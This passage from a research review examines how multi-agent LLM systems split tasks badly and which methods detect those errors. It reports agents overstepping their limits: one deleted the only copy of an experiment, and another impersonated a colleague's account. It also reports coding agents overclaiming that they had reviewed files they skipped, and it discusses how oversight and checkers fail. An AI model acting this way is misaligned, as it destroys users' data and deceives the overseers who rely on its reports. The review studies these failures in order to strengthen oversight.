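*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger set of 2,518 runs by several generations of models in software repair, terminal work and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed it.

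Invalid actions, such as commands that don't work, were the most common kind of mistake, but most resulted from something earlier in the run. Reasoning and planning errors were more likely to start a failure, so counting visible errors would direct attention to the wrong ones. A model classified the errors as causes or consequences, and its labels agreed only moderately with a second model's (a kappa of 0.64).

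A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. We would expect this if mistakes spoil later steps, as in the chains described earlier. But wrong steps would also cluster in harder tasks, even if no mistake caused another. We can't tell from the logs alone how much each effect contributes.

Noticing a mistake was neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery. Agents repairing software often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents doing general terminal work were more likely to notice a mistake, but they stayed stuck without such feedback. The results for software, which many of the logs come from, may therefore not hold for tasks with no tests to run.

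In some runs that the benchmarks scored as solved, the agent had also done serious damage. In one, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project then built successfully, so the run passed.

In 92 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues traced, no action touched a shared or outside system. They describe a case where one did, from a different benchmark that simulates a software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex to reply. The agent's screen had shown both the duplicate name and the wrong recipient. Returning the agent to an earlier point in its work would not have undone the name change.

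### Reports from users and tests of newer agents

Users can notice failures that logs don't record and benchmarks don't test. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong from the user's point of view. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. The complaints fall into 23 types, including agents exceeding their authority, misreporting what they had done, and running for a long time without progress.

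They then described these failures to 73 experienced users. The failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. People who had never encountered a particular failure thought it would be harder to notice than people who had. Because participants were judging descriptions, these results don't measure what people catch in practice.

The posts can't provide a failure rate either, as Mittal and colleagues acknowledge, because people often choose to post about unusual or infuriating cases. The study also left out cases where an agent wasn't able to do the task. A bad split that led to an ordinary wrong answer might therefore not appear, and users who did complain would mostly have seen the result and not the plan behind it.

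Detailed logs from the newest models are still scarce. Who&When's CaptainAgent teams ran on GPT-4o, and the coding study began collecting runs in May 2025. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence on later models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5. In one experiment, six models reviewed material containing planted defects, either alone or with instructions to delegate substantial parts to subagents.

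| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegation clearly helped here. A review of many files is easy to divide, and an agent working alone tended to leave much of the material unread. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a defect comes from how two files interact and each file goes to a different subagent.

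According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the study, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap. So in more than half of all runs, a reader could not have told from the final report which files had been skipped.

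## Methods for detecting and repairing a bad decomposition

A bad split does the least damage if someone finds it before the workers start. There are no answers to check at that point, so the available methods compare the original task with the list of subtasks. Most of these methods come from fact-checking.

### Scoring a split in advance

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* proposes a measure called DecompScore. A language model judges which subclaims the original sentence supports, and the score is the average number of supported subclaims per text. On one set of model-written biographies, the paper's own splitting prompt scored 42.3, the FActScore prompt about 32 and the WiCE prompt 20.0. Only 0.2 of the WiCE prompt's subclaims per biography lacked support, so it scored lowest mainly because it splits text less finely.

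The paper recommends deleting every unsupported subclaim, which removes anything the splitter invented. This removed about four subclaims per biography from the output of a splitter based on grammatical analysis, which had invented claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". But deletion can't restore what a splitter left out, and DecompScore has no list of required content to compare the split with.

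Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measure omissions by having a model list each piece of information in a sentence, mark the pieces that evidence could confirm or refute, and check whether the subclaims include them. They also test whether each subclaim follows from the source and whether it contains enough context to be checked alone.

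In the context test, a model rewrites the subclaim with as much context as possible, and the system searches for evidence on both versions and compares the verdicts. In one example, the source sentence mentions John Smith's support for government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. The subclaim "John Smith supports government regulations" sounds complete, but the system might reject it after finding that he opposes regulation in healthcare. By contrast, a subclaim about "the court" that halted the 2000 Florida recount needs no more context, because only one court fits. Missing context counts as a fault only if it changes the verdict or leads to evidence about something else.

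Metropolitansky and Larson applied these tests to four splitters, including their own, Claimify. All four used GPT-4o to split 396 answers from Bing Chat.

| Splitter | Subclaims that follow from the source | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Subclaims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
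| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's subclaims almost always followed from the source but missed 44% of the checkable details, so a test of faithfulness alone would have rated it best. DnD covered the most details, but about one in nine of its subclaims did not follow from the source. For every splitter, about a fifth of subclaims failed the context test.

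Claimify deliberately discards any ambiguous sentence whose meaning the surrounding text doesn't settle, including any clear parts. It labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated", so an overseer can at least find out what is missing.

The coverage test relies on its own decomposition. If the model's list for the drug claim includes "A cut deaths more than B", the test will reveal the missing comparison, but if the list is only "drug A", "drug B", "deaths" and "over 65", the bad split gets a perfect score.

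Adding context to a subclaim can introduce new errors. In one biography, a splitter expanded "He began his wrestling career" to identify the man, a Mexican wrestler, but also gave him another wrestler's name. A checker that saw only the longer version rejected a true statement. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) avoids this by giving the checker both versions, the short one to judge and the long one as background.

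Wanner and colleagues found that the share of supported subclaims in one set of biographies ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%, depending on how they split the text and what context the checker saw. With one splitter, adding context changed 17% of verdicts, nearly all from false to true. The split can therefore change a factuality score substantially, but a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Automatic repair

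*CREDENCE* describes a system that checks splits and tries to repair them. Unlike the learned splitters described earlier, it needs no training. A program looks for subclaims that still combine two statements, missing names, dates and numbers, and repetition. It fixes what it can by rule and may then ask the model to try once more. On news sentences, this raised the share of names, dates and numbers preserved by Gemini 2.5 Flash from 84.4% to 99.8%.

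Rule-based repair was less dependable. For Qwen3-8B, it cut the share of subclaims that combined two statements from 8.7% to 4.0% on sentences built with much the same splitting rules, but the share stayed at 6.6% on Wikipedia sentences. Asking the model to try again also made this fault worse in about 4% of cases.

The paper also compared final verdicts on five collections of claims, using the same checking model throughout. Its splits gave higher accuracy than FActScore-style splits on all five, by 1 to 22 percentage points. The largest gain over not splitting was on scientific claims, where accuracy rose from 54% to 80%. However, about two thirds of those claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have been 66% accurate. Part of the gain may come from the paper's rule for combining verdicts, which rejects a claim if any subclaim fails.

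The system's checks don't detect when a split loses the relation between two claims. One of the paper's examples is "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." The system splits this into "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline". Each subclaim makes a single statement and the time is still there, but neither subclaim states that the crash caused the outage. The system's prompt includes an instruction to turn "A because B" into A and B. If someone had taken the website down for maintenance just before the crash, both subclaims would be true and the original would be false.

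### Testing whether the parts imply the whole

A joint-implication check would catch this fault. It assumes that every subclaim is true and asks whether the original claim could still be false. If *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>n</sub> are the subclaims and *C* is the original claim, a sound split has to satisfy

(c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> and … and c<sub>n</sub>) ⇒ C

For the drug claim, the checker looks for a case in which drug A cut deaths, drug B cut deaths and the patients were over 65, but A did not do better than B. It can easily find one. If A prevents two deaths per 100 patients and B prevents four, all three subclaims are true and the original claim is false. This is the second row of the table in the first section, where the system accepted a false claim. The checker needs only the original claim and the three subclaims to find this case, not medical evidence.

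The opposite direction is also worth testing, by assuming that the original is true and checking whether any subclaim could be false. In the table's third row, where drug B prevents no deaths, the original is true but "drug B cut deaths" is false. A strict judge computing DecompScore would flag the same subclaim as unsupported. Deleting that subclaim would keep the system from wrongly rejecting the true claim in the third row, but the system would still accept the false claim in the second row, and no subtask would mention drug B.

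The counterexamples suggest a better split. One worker reports how many deaths A prevented per 100 patients over 65, another reports the same for B, and the recombination step accepts the claim if A's number is larger. In general, correct answers to the subtasks must always determine the correct answer to the whole task. Prover-estimator debate assumes that its splits meet this requirement.

It is less clear how well models can perform this check on realistic splits. The nearest evidence comes from Metropolitansky and Larson, who tested models on the reverse check, whether each subclaim follows from its source. GPT-4o's judgments differed from the researchers' labels on five of 80 subclaims. Those of an older model built to judge implication differed on 12 or 32, depending on the setup. Judging whether the subclaims together imply the original is probably harder, because the checker has to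 notice what is missing.

The check also misses some faults. The checker reads the subclaims side by side, so it may miss that a phrase like "the patients" would be unclear to a worker who sees only that subclaim. An undivided claim passes automatically, and so does one split into far too many pieces if nothing is missing. A very strict checker will also reject good splits that rely on common knowledge. For a large body of research, such as the ten papers on scheming, deciding whether the parts establish the conclusion may be as hard as judging the work without splitting it.

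### Asking questions at the hand-off

Some faults show up only when a worker receives a subtask. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents. It decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to ask, so that the team can fix the message before work continues. The model first learned to imitate a larger model's questions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded questions that resolved the problem and penalised repeated ones.

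AgentAsk raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in four existing agent frameworks. GPT-5 in the same role raised it by 4.4 to 4.7 points but cost more. On school mathematics problems in one framework, GPT-5 added 29% to the running time and 34% to the cost, while AgentAsk added 8% and 5%.

Questions worked best when a message lacked information. One question settled 82.5% of these cases, compared with 58.3% of unclear references and 49.5% of cases where the receiving agent lacked the necessary skill. Lin and colleagues counted a problem as settled if no further question was needed, which doesn't guarantee that the answer was right.

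AgentAsk doesn't change how the team divides its work. It might ask which patients a subclaim refers to, but "Did drug B cut deaths?" is already clear, and a worker can answer it without learning about the comparison. Re-grounding would give the worker a better chance of noticing the missing comparison, because it shows the original task.

### Changing or duplicating the split

Splitting on demand, as in ADaPT, divides a subtask further when a worker reports failing at it. This helps when a subtask is too large, but not when it is the wrong subtask and the worker completes it successfully.

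An overseer can instead have two decomposers split the task independently, let workers complete both versions, and compare the final answers. If one decomposer produces the three drug subclaims and the other asks for the number of deaths each drug prevented, the two versions will disagree whenever the first gives a wrong verdict. The overseer then knows that something is wrong, but not which version to trust. Worker errors also cause disagreements, and the method takes about twice as much work.

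Comparing verdicts from two decomposers helps less when they make the same mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong verdicts agree, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Suppose each decomposer's splits lead to a wrong verdict on 5% of tasks. If these failures are independent, both verdicts are wrong on 0.25% of tasks. If half of the failures come from features of a task that mislead both decomposers, both verdicts are wrong on about 2.6% of tasks, ten times as many.

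### Finding the first wrong step after a failure

After a run fails, an automatic tool can search the log for the decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose correction alone would have rescued the run.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes agent accuracy, how often a tool identifies the right agent, from step accuracy, how often it identifies the right step. Step accuracy is more demanding because an agent can act many times in one run. A planner might split the task, hand out new work and combine the results, so knowing that the planner was at fault isn't enough to tell whether the error was in the split.

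When Zhang and colleagues published Who&When in 2025, the best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%. *DCFA* (2026) describes two of the benchmark's procedures. In one, a model inspects the log a step at a time. In the other, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake and repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left. Halving the log takes few decisions, but one wrong choice excludes the mistake from the rest of the search. A model that picked the right half 80% of the time would find the mistake in a 64-step log only 26% of the time.

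Newer tools often use models trained to find the mistake. AgenTracer, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses for comparison, is an eight-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,500 labelled failures. The paper's own method scores every action and treats the lowest-scoring one as the mistake. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a small system that scores the steps without generating text. On Who&When, it identified the mistaken step more accurately than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Its scores also depend on where a step comes in the log, so part of its advantage may come from exploiting where decisive mistakes usually occur.

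A tool can score higher on this benchmark without being better at finding bad splits. Wang and colleagues traced many of these failures to a point before the human-labelled step, often a plan. A tool that correctly identified the plan as the source of the failure would lose points in those cases. Scoring actions one by one may also miss omissions, because a plan that lacks a subtask can look sensible.

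All these tools also work only if someone knows that the run failed. When a fact-checker accepts the false drug claim, nobody has a reason to open the log.

### Planting errors to test the overseer

An overseer who never rejects a split may be getting good splits or missing the bad ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors, called canaries, in agents' output to find out which. If a reviewer misses them, the organisation can arrange a break, a change of task or more training.

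An audit of this kind for decomposition errors could work as follows:

1. Collect tasks whose splits experts have verified.
2. Damage some of the splits, with one fault in each. For example, remove a subtask, drop a comparison, replace a name with a pronoun or reverse two steps that depend on each other.
3. Give a correct answer to every subtask as it now stands, so that only the split is at fault.
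4. Mix the damaged splits with sound ones and show them to the overseer in the usual format.
5. Count how many damaged splits of each type the overseer rejects, and how many sound ones.

The audit needs sound splits as well as faulty ones, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. It also needs enough cases to give a precise estimate. If an overseer catches 30 of 40 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%. Estimates for each type of fault would be even less certain.

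Auditors can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real faults the overseer misses. If an overseer who catches 75% of planted faults finds six real ones, there were probably about eight, and two went unnoticed. This assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to notice. Planted ones may be easier, because auditors can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. The audit also requires verified splits, so it works only for tasks that people can already judge.

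Canaries can also test workers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an agent to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that the file is missing. Splitting on demand relies on workers to report such problems, so it would fail if a worker invented a summary instead.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The checker in these methods is often a language model similar to the decomposer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap, after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. They found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

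These results concern mistakes in general, not decomposition specifically. But if a decomposer leaves out the comparison because it considers two separate facts sufficient, a similar model may well accept the split for the same reason. Suppose 5% of splits are faulty and each of two checkers misses 20% of the faults. Faulty splits that get past both checkers make up 0.2% of all splits if the checkers miss faults independently, but 1% if they miss the same faults, because the second checker then catches nothing that the first missed.

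Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases, but if their failures were perfectly correlated, this would happen 10% of the time. Dung and Mai compared seven approaches to alignment, including debate and iterated amplification, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that would defeat one would also defeat others.

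A checker chosen for its differences from the decomposer may therefore be better than one chosen for accuracy alone. Goel and colleagues found some support for this in a related setting, where a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. The strong model's gains depended crucially on knowledge that one model had and the other lacked. A checker similar to the decomposer might also do better with a different task, such as listing what a sound decomposition would need before it sees the actual one.

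### Why human review may not solve the problem

People could serve as a different kind of checker, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills the job requires. Agents produce more material than people can follow, and reviewers who face a long series of approval requests stop reading them closely. Reviewers also tend to accept a system's suggestion, especially if they see it before forming a view. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Even a plan that the agent follows exactly can leave out something the task needs.

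Poor review can also affect later models. If developers use approvals as a training signal, models may learn to produce simple plans that are easy to skim. A plan with a missing subtask is shorter and simpler than a complete one, so this training could encourage omissions.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person can evaluate a search result at leisure but has to keep track of an agent's plan while the agent carries it out. They are replying to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Theirs is a position paper that draws on studies of many kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how much worse people become at noticing bad splits. In the Gemini experiments described earlier, which provide more direct evidence, people corrected fewer of the model's mistakes when they worked from its subtasks than when they worked alone.

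Mitchell and colleagues make several suggestions that would apply to decomposition errors. Reviewers could write down what the task requires before they see the split, which would make an omission easier to notice. The system could ask reviewers what assumption their approval rests on. Managers could also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers shouldn't be people who benefit when the work passes.

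### Which methods detect which errors

The table leaves out failure attribution, which can in principle point to any of these errors once someone knows a run has failed. It also leaves out audits with planted errors, because they test the overseer rather than the split.

| Decomposition error | Methods that can detect it | Methods that usually miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Coverage scores, joint-implication check, comparison of independent splits | DecompScore, questions at hand-offs, splitting on demand |
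| Lost relation | Joint-implication check, comparison of independent splits, coverage scores if the relation is on the list | DecompScore, checks for missing names and numbers, questions at hand-offs, splitting on demand |
| Lost context | Context test, questions at hand-offs | DecompScore, joint-implication check |
| Too fine or too coarse | Checks for repeated or combined statements, splitting on demand (too coarse only) | Coverage scores, joint-implication check |
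| Wrong order or dependency | Automatic checks for missing inputs, questions at hand-offs | DecompScore, coverage scores, context test, joint-implication check |
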